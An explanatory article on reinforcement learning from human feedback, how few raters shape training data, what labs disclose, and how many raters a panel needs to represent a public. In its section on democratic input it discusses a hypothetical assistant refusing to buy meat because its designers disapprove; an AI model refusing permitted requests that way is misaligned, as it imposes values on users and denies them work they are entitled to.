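# When a small group of raters can stand in for a public in human feedback for AI

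## How human feedback is collected and who gives it

In artificial intelligence, human feedback consists of people's judgements of a model's outputs, which developers use to train the model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. This makes them fluent but not especially helpful or careful, since much of what people have written is neither. Developers use human feedback to add much of the missing helpfulness and care, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

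A rater is anyone whose judgement of model outputs, or of the principles a model should follow, helps to shape an AI model. The literature also calls raters annotators, labellers or crowdworkers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites a Microsoft figure of 1.2 billion consumer users of AI. Yet some influential training datasets came mostly from a couple of dozen people. Whether such a small group can stand in for a public depends on how it was formed and what the feedback is for.

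### From a single choice to a trained model

RLHF rests on comparisons because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, and nobody has managed to write down a formula for what makes an answer good. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that describes practice as of 2026, treats the comparisons as a proxy for preferences that developers cannot specify directly. The usual recipe, as Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, set it out, has four steps:

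1. Developers take a language model that has already learned from text. Often they train it a little further on example answers that people wrote.
2. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Raters do this many thousands of times, and the record of their choices is the preference data.
3. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to that record. Its input is a prompt with an answer, and its output is a single number, higher for the kind of answer that raters tended to pick.
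4. Developers train the first model to score well. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

Suppose someone asks how to tell a landlord that they are moving out early, and a rater sees two answers, a blunt three-line letter and a warm page of advice. Picking the letter means only that the rater thinks it is better than the other answer. Some studies show raters four answers, or as many as nine, and some let them mark how much better the preferred answer is. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie, and the developers then kept only which answer was preferred. Kirk and colleagues note that most interfaces also lack a way to reject both answers. This is a problem when the question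 is whether an answer does harm, because a rater who finds both offensive still has to choose one.

The third step has a simple piece of mathematics behind it. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers. The standard assumption is that

probability that a rater picks A = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two responses have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A one-point lead raises the chance of choosing the higher-scoring response to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible across the whole dataset.

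In the standard version every comparison counts once, whoever made it, so a rater who makes 10,000 comparisons has a hundred times the weight of one who makes 100. The reward model also reduces disagreement to a single number. If 70 raters in 100 prefer the letter and 30 prefer the page of advice, the best-fitting lead for the letter is about 0.85 points. The reward model does not record who the 30 were or whether they had something in common, and training then pushes the language model towards the letter for everybody. By the fourth step no person needs to read the outputs, because the reward model stands in for the raters, who stood in for the public.

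Developers usually repeat this loop, because comparisons help most when the answers come from a recent version of the model in training. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as lasting about six weeks, with a new batch of comparisons each week, and puts the price of a small contract at around $500,000. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed written instructions beforehand, and the buyer expects to discard a fair share of the early batches for poor quality. This schedule probably leaves little time to recruit a careful sample of raters.

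Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. It uses the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers to adjust the language model directly, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. This is simpler to run, but it still depends on the same raters' choices.

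A constitution is a written set of principles for training or judging a model; OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the original method, an AI model replaces the human rater and compares two answers using a principle, and developers train on its choices. One of Anthropic's published principles is "Please choose the response that is most respectful of everyone's privacy". The human judgement comes mainly from the people who word the constitution, and in the first study of this kind those people were the researchers themselves.

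According to Lambert, it is not known how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from humans and how much from AI. In mathematics, a developer can build preference pairs without raters by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. This method does not work for tact or political balance, where there is no answer key and where people differ most.

### How few people have supplied the judgements

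Kirk and colleagues reviewed 95 papers on learning from human feedback, most of them found in a search that closed in February 2023. Fifty of the papers used feedback to steer large language models. Most of the studies employed fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate the model, and within those small groups a few people often did much of the work. In Anthropic's 2022 study of a helpful and harmless assistant, 20 people gave 80% of the feedback. In OpenAI's study of WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web, five people gave half of it.

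If divided evenly, those shares come to 4% of the data for each of the 20 Anthropic raters and 10% for each of the five OpenAI raters. If one of those five favoured long answers or a confident tone, that preference would have affected about a tenth of the data used to train the reward model. Even a dataset with tens of thousands of comparisons can reflect the preferences of only a few people.

Kirk and colleagues describe the typical rater as an English-speaking crowdworker in the United States, aged 25 to 34, with a Master's degree. But they found that only nine of the 50 papers documented their raters solidly, for example with demographic breakdowns, so this description relies on the minority of teams that kept good records. The recruiting channels are clearer. Researchers hired raters through the piecework and freelance marketplaces Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork, or through the data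 companies Scale AI and Surge AI. In at least 13 papers, the authors did some of the raters' work themselves, such as writing starter questions or judging the results.

Researchers also shape feedback through the instructions they write. The WebGPT team gave raters long guidelines meant to remove ambiguity, whereas Anthropic's team let raters interpret helpfulness and harmlessness as they saw fit. Raters who follow strict guidelines apply the laboratory's judgement, so replacing them with a representative sample of the country would change little. When raters use their own judgement, any claim to represent a public depends much more on who they are. In practice the distinction is less clear, since several teams with strict guidelines still found that their raters often disagreed.

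A small pool of raters is enough for some questions. If nearly everyone would agree on which of two summaries leaves out the main point, five raters will do about as well as five thousand. A small pool becomes worrying when people disagree about the answer.

Later studies still use small pools, though some teams now describe them better. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) reports about a year of work with 7 internal and 40 external annotators on systems that look up documents before they answer. The annotators wrote conversations rather than ranking outputs. The internal group was also much older, at 60 and over, which would matter a good deal if anyone treated its preferences as the public's. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used a larger pool of 550 raters and published a demographic breakdown. It used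 their judgements to test models rather than train them. Each test scenario received ten independent judgements, for a total of about 23,000, or about 42 per person if the work was evenly divided. Raters could also give a neutral answer, and did so 7% of the time.

Companies have a far bigger source of feedback in their own users. ChatGPT has shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, and many products have a thumbs-up button. Lambert adds that some applications use these clicks for training and others only to compare models. Users choose whether to respond, so even a large group of respondents may differ from the users who don't.

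### What laboratories disclose

Outsiders mostly cannot tell how many raters gave feedback for the models in wide use today. Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models, and that as of 2026 no developer of an open model has published all of its human preference data with an explanation of how it collected them. NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections are the largest recent public releases of such data.

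In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the broadest check on company practice, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The companies averaged 31% on the 12 indicators that concern how they acquired their training data. IBM scored 100%, Google and Meta 33% each, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8%, and xAI, Mistral and Midjourney 0%. The scores apply to flagship models of 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.

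A company can earn full marks, as IBM did, without stating how many people took part in making its data or how it chose them. Only three of the twelve indicators deal with new human-made data, and they cover its main sources, the developer's instructions, and the workers' pay, location and protection. A company can even earn the third point by disclosing that it does not know its data workers' conditions. OpenAI earned none of the three. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, on the o3 model, marks each as "Not disclosed", and OpenAI's only point among the twelve came from naming its web crawler and explaining how sites can opt out.

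Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, is more than 200 pages long, and its section on crowd workers is two sentences. Anthropic states that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and that it requires fair pay and safe working conditions. The section does not report how many workers there are, how the platforms find them, or what they know. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences in the training section of the next card, published in November.

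OpenAI published its fullest recent statement on the training data of a single model, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (July 2026), because European law requires one. In it, OpenAI reports that it and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, and that "experienced professionals" helped make data resembling real office work. OpenAI also says it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings. The summary omits how many professionals took part, what fields they work in, how OpenAI found them, and whether they compared outputs or wrote examples. California also has a disclosure law, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and general.

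Companies have commercial reasons to guard their training data, and Wan and colleagues cite copyright lawsuits as another reason. Neither seems a strong reason to withhold the number of raters and a sentence on how they were recruited. Kirk and colleagues went somewhat further in 2023, asking for a pseudonymous rater code on every item of feedback, so that readers can see how much each person contributed, and for a statement of the raters' backgrounds as far as privacy allows.

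### Whom the few are supposed to speak for

Disclosure would help only if it came with a clear claim about whom the raters represent, and making that claim requires some terms from survey research. As an example, the cooks at a school of 1,000 pupils are thinking of replacing Friday's pasta with curry.

The target population is the set of people whose views the feedback should reflect, here all 1,000 pupils. Somebody has to decide who belongs in it, and one could argue for including the cooks. The rater pool is everyone whose judgement ends up in the data, say the 80 pupils who dropped a card into a box. A panel is a small group chosen to give feedback on behalf of more people, such as 12 pupils the head teacher invites to taste both dishes.

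A panel is representative if it matches the target population on whatever is being measured, within a stated margin. Suppose 60% of the school would choose the curry and the kitchen accepts an error of ten percentage points. If seven of the 12 panel members choose curry, or 58%, the panel is representative on that question. It may still be unrepresentative on another, such as how large the portions should be. A panel is diverse if it contains many relevant kinds of people, whatever their share of the school. A panel with a vegan, a pupil who avoids gluten and a pupil with a nut allergy is diverse even if the school has only three vegans. It will quickly notice that the curry contains cashews, but it may badly misjudge how the whole school would vote.

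By these definitions, most of the groups described so far are rater pools and not panels. A vendor found people who were available and could do the work, sometimes after a screening test of how far they agreed with the researchers, and nobody picked them to speak for anyone else. A developer who did want a panel could choose it in five ways, each with its own reason for expecting the few to match the many:

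- by chance, as when the school draws 12 names from the register;
- by demographic matching, so that the 12 have the same mix of ages, sexes and backgrounds as the school;
- by influence, taking the pupils whose opinions the others tend to pick up;
- by expertise, taking people who know about food or have judged it well before;
- by skill at reporting others' views, taking pupils who are good at predicting what their classmates will eat, and asking them for that prediction in place of their own preference.

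## What a small group of raters can be asked to stand in for

Whether the school's 12 tasters can stand in for all the pupils depends on what the cooks want to know, even if the tasters have exactly the same mix of ages, sexes and backgrounds as the others. The 12 give a rough guide to the share of pupils who would choose curry, but a single taster can find out whether the curry contains nuts by reading the label.

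Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, traced the word "representative" through the history of statistics and politics and found no single meaning. Some people use it for a typical case, some for a sample with the same proportions as the population, and some for any group that leaves nobody out. They conclude that the word can rarely stand alone, and that it misleads unless the speaker says in what way and to what extent a group is representative. No smaller group can match the population in every respect. Calling raters representative is therefore meaningless unless one specifies a target population and a target quantity, which is what the feedback should recover.

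### The target quantity

A developer could reasonably want any of these from raters:

- a fact, such as whether a dose is safe;
- the designers' own judgement, applied to cases they have not looked at;
- an average, such as how rude people find a reply on a scale from 1 to 7;
- a majority choice between two replies;
- the whole distribution of views, including how many people hold each one;
- the interests of the people with most to lose.

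A public's average rating and the spread of its ratings are different targets, because replies with the same average can have different spreads. If every rater gives one reply a 4 for rudeness, while half give another reply a 1 and half give it a 7, both replies average 4. *Justice After Identity* (2026) adds fundamental rights as another competing target, and warns that a model can reflect majority values while placing serious burdens on minorities.

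Even "what the group prefers" is ambiguous. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters who rank three options:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8). These results form a cycle, so the method drops the narrowest, A over B, and B wins. Because each method picks a different winner, a developer could have a panel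 that perfectly reproduces the views of all 23 voters and still not know which option to train towards.

### Three jobs a rater can do

The raters' role also depends on the target quantity. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority, and argues that developers rarely make clear which one they intend.

In extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. The designers therefore have no reason to defer to a rater they think is wrong. OpenAI's 2022 study of InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, is a clear example. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and one of their hiring tests counted against candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne thinks extension suits matters of style, such as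 whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because a company may choose the tone of its own product.

Raters who serve as evidence tell designers something the designers don't already know. If the designers want facts, the raters need to know the subject. If those facts are about harm, a diverse group can do better than one that matches the population's proportions, because people often notice harms to their own group that outsiders miss. To learn what a community thinks, designers can either sample its members and ask for their own views or find people who are good at judging what the community thinks.

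American crop statistics went from one of these methods to the other. In 1862 the magazine *American Agriculturist* asked readers in every town to pick a man of good judgement to estimate the local harvest, and the new Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. Chasalow and Levy recount that the estimates had problems by the 1920s, partly because neighbours misled the reporters. Farmers then began to report only on their own farms. The exceptional judgement that had qualified reporters for the job became a drawback, since exceptional farmers may not have ordinary farms.

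*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that a rater's choice often expresses no real preference. Adding more raters who have no view makes the result more precise without making it evidence of a preference.

In the authority role, the raters' answers bind the designers because of who the raters are, whether or not the answers are likely to be right. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". A lone crowdworker has no such authority. A group might acquire it if its members are chosen by a random or representative process and the developer agrees to be bound, though why a lottery should confer authority is a separate question. Real cases are hard to find. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have both started public deliberations about values, but neither has fully built the results into its models. As long as a company is free to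 reject the results, the participants seem to be supplying evidence rather than exercising authority.

Each role comes with its own way of choosing raters, checking them and combining their answers:

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check them | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own answers, or with one another | Majority verdict; disagreement counts as error |
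| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | See whether they agree with one another | Majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A proportionate sample, or people good at reading the community | Neither agreement nor the designers' answers is a fair test | Keep the share who hold each view |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither agreement nor the designers' answers is a fair test | A moral question; majority rule is the usual starting point |

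### Why authority and extension do not mix

Coyne calls combining authority and extension "flatly inconsistent". Raters with authority count because they speak for the public independently of the designers. A designer who selects them for agreement, trains them on worked examples or overrules them when they deviate removes the independence that made their answers count.

In a hypothetical case, a developer draws 100 people by lot to decide whether a model should joke about religion. They split 60 to 40 in favour, and the model's designers are also in favour. Before the vote, everyone takes a screening test with an answer key written by the designers, which removes half of the 40 opponents and a tenth of the 60 supporters. The vote is then 54 to 20. The developer can announce that the public backs the policy by nearly three to one, although much of that margin came from a test that favoured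 the designers' own opinion.

Coyne uses the term "self-defeat" for design choices that undermine each other in this way. Public claims that don't match the design are another problem, because they can shift responsibility onto raters who never had control. InstructGPT's researchers avoided this second problem by saying openly that the preferences were their own. But they told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard, so one rater may have followed company policy, another personal conscience and another a guess at what most people think.

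A panel with authority can still remove a member who clicks at random. Anthropic's 2022 team didn't filter raters by agreement but did ban a few whose work was very poor. On a contested question, it is hard to tell poor work from an unwelcome opinion. It seems safe to screen raters on whether they read the text, but not on whether they reached the designers' conclusion.

The other combinations are less of a problem. Designers who want their model to follow the community's standards should choose raters who know or share those standards. Evidence and authority can also go together, as they do in a court jury. People accept a jury's verdict partly because the jurors are likely to be right and partly because they were chosen at random.

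### Nine doctors and three questions

Suppose a developer hires nine hospital doctors to judge a health chatbot and asks them three questions. Is the dose in this reply correct? Would most patients be offended by this reply, which bluntly tells a cancer patient how long people with the disease tend to live? And should the chatbot discuss assisted dying when a user brings it up?

The dosage question is about a fact, and nine doctors are probably enough to answer it. If each is right 90% of the time and they err independently, the majority will be wrong less than once in a thousand cases. At 80% each, it will be wrong about once in 50. But their errors may not be independent. Nine doctors who learned the dose from the same outdated guideline provide little more evidence than one. Choosing doctors who match the country in age or income would not fix that.

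The offence question calls for evidence about a community, in this case patients. The doctors aren't a sample of patients, so they would have to judge patients' reactions accurately, and there is reason to doubt that they can. *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis* compared what patients wanted with what their own doctors believed they wanted. On whether a patient wished to know the risk of dying within a year, the two matched in 55% of 518 cases. The kappa score was 0.066, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In Taiwan, *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care* found that nearly 90% of patients favoured supportive care at the end of life, while only 15.8% of physicians thought their patients did. Neither study measured offence, but judging the wishes of one's own patients ought to be easier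 than judging the reactions of strangers. It would be better to ask patients themselves, though nine are too few because of sampling error. The developer should also record the share of patients who are offended, not just the verdict, because a reply can offend 45% of patients and still be judged inoffensive by the majority.

The assisted-dying question is different again, because reasonable people still disagree about it and no independent standard settles it. Coyne thinks the company can appropriately either decide for itself and take responsibility for the decision (extension) or let a panel with some claim to speak for the public decide (authority). He favours authority for political controversies, since the community has to live with the result.

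The nine doctors have no such claim, and their answer could depend heavily on who recruited them and from which ward. Of the 117 doctors in *Attitudes Toward Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide Among Norwegian Palliative Care Physicians*, 73% strongly opposed legalising assisted suicide even for patients with a short time to live, and the group was significantly more opposed than Norwegian doctors in general. British doctors were more divided in a 2020 survey by the BMA, their professional association. On a law that would let doctors administer life-ending drugs, 46% were opposed, 37% supportive and 17% undecided. None of these figures answers the developer's question, because a doctor can oppose legalisation and still want a chatbot to explain the law, but they do show how much a group's views can depend on which doctors are in it.

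England's 2024 citizens' jury on assisted dying was chosen to broadly mirror the country. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Who took part in the Citizens' Jury?*, organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, and a computer picked 34 of the volunteers by lottery. Thirty took part and 28 voted. *Citizens' Jury exploring public views on assisted dying*, the facilitator's account, reports that 20 favoured changing the law, 7 opposed it and 1 was undecided. Even this jury only made recommendations. The council's 2026 briefing for a parliamentary debate, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Second Reading*, presents the jury as a way to learn how and why people form their views, and leaves measuring public opinion to polls.

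### Why the public should have a say at all

Some people want developers to involve the public in such questions rather than leave them all to specialists in ethics. They give two reasons: public input leads to better decisions, and people have a right to a say in rules that constrain them. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine both reasons in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* and find that each needs more argument than its defenders usually give.

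The argument that public input leads to better decisions rests on the idea that people know what is good for them, or at least know it better than experts do. Conitzer and colleagues add that a wider group is less likely to miss something important and that more people will accept the result. Rose (2026) also argues on practical grounds, in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, that public input would ease anxiety about AI and increase its use.

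Steingrüber and Baum reply that people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests, and that anyone who accuses experts of bias has to show that the public would do better. They also doubt the mathematical argument for large groups, Condorcet's jury theorem. A majority of 101 independent voters is right about 98% of the time if each voter has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Real voters influence one another, and nobody has shown that they do better than chance on moral questions about AI. Experts could also vote and claim the same benefit. And the theorem assumes that there is a correct answer, which is in tension with the uncertainty about moral truth that led people to propose a vote.

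Defenders can point out that weaker versions of the theorem allow for some dependence between voters. They can also argue case by case, without claiming that the public always does better. For instance, the people who receive the replies know something that an ethicist doesn't about whether a reply is confusing or humiliating.

The argument that people have a right to a say doesn't depend on whether their say improves results. Steingrüber and Baum think its most promising form concerns coercion. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers disapprove, the designers are imposing their values on the user. To turn this into an argument for democratic control, a defender has to show that such a refusal can be coercive, that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could not solve the problem another way.

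There are objections to each step. A user who can switch to another assistant, or walk to the butcher, is no more coerced than the customer of a vegan supermarket. Experts could therefore avoid coercion by ensuring that people can choose among differently trained models. One reply is that people often lack this choice, for example when an employer or a public office picks one system for everybody. Steingrüber and Baum accept that an assistant could be coercive if it became the standard way to shop, and they want safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems that all follow the same values.

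Experts might also justify their rules without a vote, for example by weighting each moral view by how likely it is to be right. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 70% chance that refusing to buy meat is slightly better than complying (+1) and a 30% chance that it seriously wrongs the user (−5). Refusing scores 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, so the assistant should buy the meat. A defender of democracy can object that the user never agreed to those weights, but then has to explain why agreement matters so much when so many other moral claims are in doubt. Steingrüber and Baum suggest one possible answer, that people can be more certain that coercion needs a justification than they are about most moral questions.

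The last two objections are about democratic procedure itself. The first is that somebody has to set the rules of the vote before anyone votes, and some of those affected may reasonably reject those rules. This objection seems weaker than it looks, since somebody also has to choose the experts. The second is that people who disagree deeply will agree only on principles too vague to guide a model. Majority voting avoids that problem but binds the losers to principles they reject. Coyne notes that the losers have more reason to accept the result when the same people vote on many issues and can expect to win some of them, which is a reason to give a panel more than one question.

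Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public input, at least for some uses. Whether a small panel can stand in for the public depends largely on why a developer thinks the public should be consulted. If the aim is better decisions, nine people who can reliably predict the public's answer are as good as the public. But if people have a right to a say, predicting their answer is not enough, just as a perfect opinion poll would not entitle a government to cancel an election.

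### Which public

The developer has to say who the public is. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that "the values of humanity" is unsuitable as a target, because the values people share everywhere, such as fairness, are too abstract to determine what a model should write. In *Who is the public?*, a report on a workshop at Berkeley, Dai (2026) finds difficulties with several narrower definitions.

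The public could be a model's users. Dai studied posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which show what users care about without prompting from a researcher. But such records don't show why people used the model or what happened afterwards, and they leave out everyone affected by AI who doesn't use it.

Raters could instead stand in for the people who answer polls and take part in studies. Researchers can ask these people the exact questions they want answered, but a typical academic study pays at most $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states. The workshop's participants were unsure how such low pay affects who signs up. Dai also describes poll results in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A developer could therefore get either answer by choosing which population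 to poll.

The public could also be anyone who comes forward with something to report. An open channel like this is probably good for finding harms that no researcher thought to ask about, but it is a poor way to estimate how common they are, since people with a complaint have more reason to write in.

The largest group that raters could be asked to stand in for is everyone a system affects. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, take this view and allow advocacy groups or regulators to speak for people who lack the technical knowledge. Conitzer and colleagues point out that small children would also need someone to speak for them. Some groups may deserve more weight than others on a given decision. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic body to set the weights, perhaps a council with expert advisers, though someone would still have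 to decide who sits on it.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends that developers define the target population before they recruit, and then set quotas for groups within it. England's jury could do this easily because it was considering one country's law and could invite adults who live there. A chatbot answers questions about assisted dying in countries where it is legal and in countries where it is a crime, so its developer would have to decide whether those users are one public or several.

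## How many randomly chosen raters are enough

Once a developer has decided which population the raters should represent, the simplest way to choose them is to draw names at random, giving every member the same chance of selection. Real panels are rarely random in this sense, because many of the people drawn decline to take part. A truly random panel is still the best case to start from, because only chance can make its answers differ from the public's, and simple formulas give the likely size of the difference.

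### Sampling error

Suppose a share p of the population would answer yes to a question, and a developer asks n people drawn at random. The share of yes answers will vary from one draw to the next. Its typical distance from p is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In the school where 60% of pupils would choose the curry, a random panel of 12 has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The cooks were willing to accept an error of ten points, and a panel of 12 stays within that margin only about 62% of the time. To stay within it 95% of the time, they would need about 85 pupils. A country of 60 million people would need about 92, so the size of the population hardly matters once the panel is a small part of it. The error shrinks with the square root of the panel's size, so halving it takes four times as many people.

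Sometimes the developer only wants to know which answer the majority prefers. With a 60/40 split, the chances are:

| Random raters | Standard error | Chance that the panel's majority matches the population's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 68% |
| 25 | 10 points | 85% |
| 101 | 5 points | 98% |

The number of raters needed depends heavily on how divided people are. With a 90/10 split, the majority view among five randomly chosen raters matches the public's 99% of the time. With a 51/49 split, 101 raters match it only about 58% of the time, and it takes about 6,800 to reach 95%. A developer usually doesn't know the split in advance, so no single panel size is enough for every question.

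Small minorities are a separate problem because a random panel may include few or none of their members. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, a random panel of 20 has about a 36% chance of including none of its members (0.95^20). A panel needs 59 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and one person is a poor guide to what the rest of the minority thinks. Even a random panel of 1,000 would include only about 50 members of the minority, so on a question that splits them 60/40, the standard error for the minority alone would be about seven percentage points. Quotas can guarantee a minority some seats, but estimates of its views will still be imprecise if it has only a few.

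### More labels from the same people

All these formulas count people, not labels, and a rater who supplies thousands of labels brings the same tastes to all of them.

Suppose a panel rates replies for rudeness on a scale from 1 to 7, and the developer wants to know how rude the public finds a model's replies on average. Some raters are stricter than others. Write B for the variance between raters, meaning how much their personal averages differ, and W for the variance within a rater, meaning how much one person's scores move around that person's own average. If n random raters each score m randomly chosen replies, and no two people score the same reply, then

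variance of the panel's average = B/n + W/(n × m)

More labels per person shrink only the second term. If B and W are both 1, ten raters with one label each give a standard error of 0.45 points on the scale. With 100 labels each, or 1,000 in total, the standard error falls to 0.32, and a million labels each would still leave it at 0.32. If the 1,000 labels came from 100 people with ten labels each, the standard error would be 0.10.

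Comparing two answers removes some of this variation, since a strict rater is strict about both. It doesn't remove a taste for long answers or a dislike of jokes, which will bias a rater's choices across comparisons.

Uneven workloads make matters worse. Survey statisticians measure the damage with the effective number of raters, which is how many equally weighted, independent raters would give the same sampling precision as the actual pool:

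effective number of raters = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

A person's weight here is the share of the labels that person gave. If everyone gave the same number, the formula returns the actual number of people. In an invented pool of 200 people, 20 give 80% of the labels and the other 180 give the rest, with the work divided evenly within each group. Each of the 20 then has a weight of 4%, and each of the 180 about 0.11%. The squares of the weights sum to about 0.0322, so the effective number of people is 1/0.0322, or about 31. On a 60/40 question, the standard error is nearly 9 points, compared with 3.5 points if all 200 had contributed equally.

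The formula also limits the effective number of raters in real pools. In OpenAI's WebGPT study, five people gave half of the feedback, so the effective number could not have been above 20, however many others took part. In Anthropic's 2022 study, 20 people gave 80% of the feedback, so the limit is about 31. Both figures err on the high side because they assume the raters were drawn at random. They also treat each person's labels as repetitions of one opinion, which is most accurate when raters are consistent.

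If some raters gave many more labels than others, a developer can partly correct the imbalance by giving each rater, rather than each label, equal weight in training. This only works if the dataset records who gave each label, and the averages for raters who gave few labels will still be noisier.

### More items or more raters per item

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between many items with a few raters each and fewer items with many raters each. Most research on this choice concerns evaluation, where researchers use human judgements as the standard for comparing two models. Three to five raters per item is common. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) showed by simulation that such designs would often miss a difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when ratings vary little. With 100 items, detecting that difference took at least ten ratings per item.

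In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) looked for the numbers of items and raters per item that would reliably distinguish two models with the fewest ratings in total. They fitted a simulator to existing datasets in which several people had judged each item. The simulator draws model A's answers from the same distribution as the human answers, and model B's from that distribution with some noise mixed in. A good design should detect that A is better. The table gives the smallest total number of ratings that did so at the 5% significance level when noise made up 30% of B's distribution, along with the number of raters per item that worked best for that total.

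| What people judged | Comparing only the most common answer | Comparing the whole spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 labels, 1 rater per item | 1,000 labels, 120 raters per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 labels, 1 rater per item | 500 labels, 80 raters per item |
| Offensiveness, with raters from 21 countries | 2,500 labels, 2 raters per item | 1,000 labels, 140 raters per item |

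The best design depends on what the developer wants to measure. One rater per item can't show whether people split 60/40 or 90/10 on that item, so a developer who wants the spread of views needs many raters per item. When only the most common answer counts, extra answers per item can make it harder to tell models apart. The simulator draws as many answers from each model as from the people, so with many draws, taking the most common answer hides model B's random errors, and B looks nearly as good as A.

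Their general advice is to use more than ten raters per item, which they found possible with 1,000 labels or fewer. The more extreme designs in the table need some caution because they cover so few items. With 140 raters per item, 1,000 labels cover only about seven. That may be enough to detect noise that the simulator adds to all items alike, but testing a real chatbot on seven replies would leave out most of what people ask it. The advice also depends on the statistical method, because confidence intervals for the same measure of spread were usually narrowest with ten raters or fewer. Nobody has yet collected data to these specifications to see if they work, which the team attributes to cost.

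Other simulations give different numbers but also find that the measure matters. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even with 1,000 items, a test based on average error needed at least 25 raters per item. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human answers, using more items and fewer raters worked better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result by Dorner and Hardt, who found that under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, a large budget can be better spent on new items than on relabelling old ones.

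The number of raters per item is different from the number of people in the pool. A thousand items with one label each could have been labelled by one person or by a thousand. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) tested the effect of pool size by varying the total number of annotators from 3 to 75 while keeping 100 documents and three judgements of each summary. The chance of detecting a real difference dropped sharply when only a few annotators made all the judgements. The same study found that collecting one judgement per summary instead of several could make a design more sensitive. For a developer who wants to know what most people prefer, paying many people to label different items once each is probably a good use of money.

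*Forest vs Tree* ignored this problem because its simulator treated every label as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, instead resampled real raters together with their habits, using datasets that record who gave each label. In the chatbot safety data, where all 123 raters had judged all 350 conversations, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one measure of spread. In the toxicity data, where the same people had judged batches of 20 comments, the smallest sufficient budget rose from 500 labels to 2,500 on several measures. Ignoring who gave each label therefore makes a dataset look more conclusive than it is.

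The number of raters needed varies so much by task that a pilot is probably more useful than a general rule. The textbook chapter *Reliability*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, teaches a suitable method called generalizability theory. Researchers first estimate how much of the variation comes from each source, such as the choice of items or disagreement among raters. They then work out how many items and raters they need for the reliability they want.

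### Getting more out of each answer

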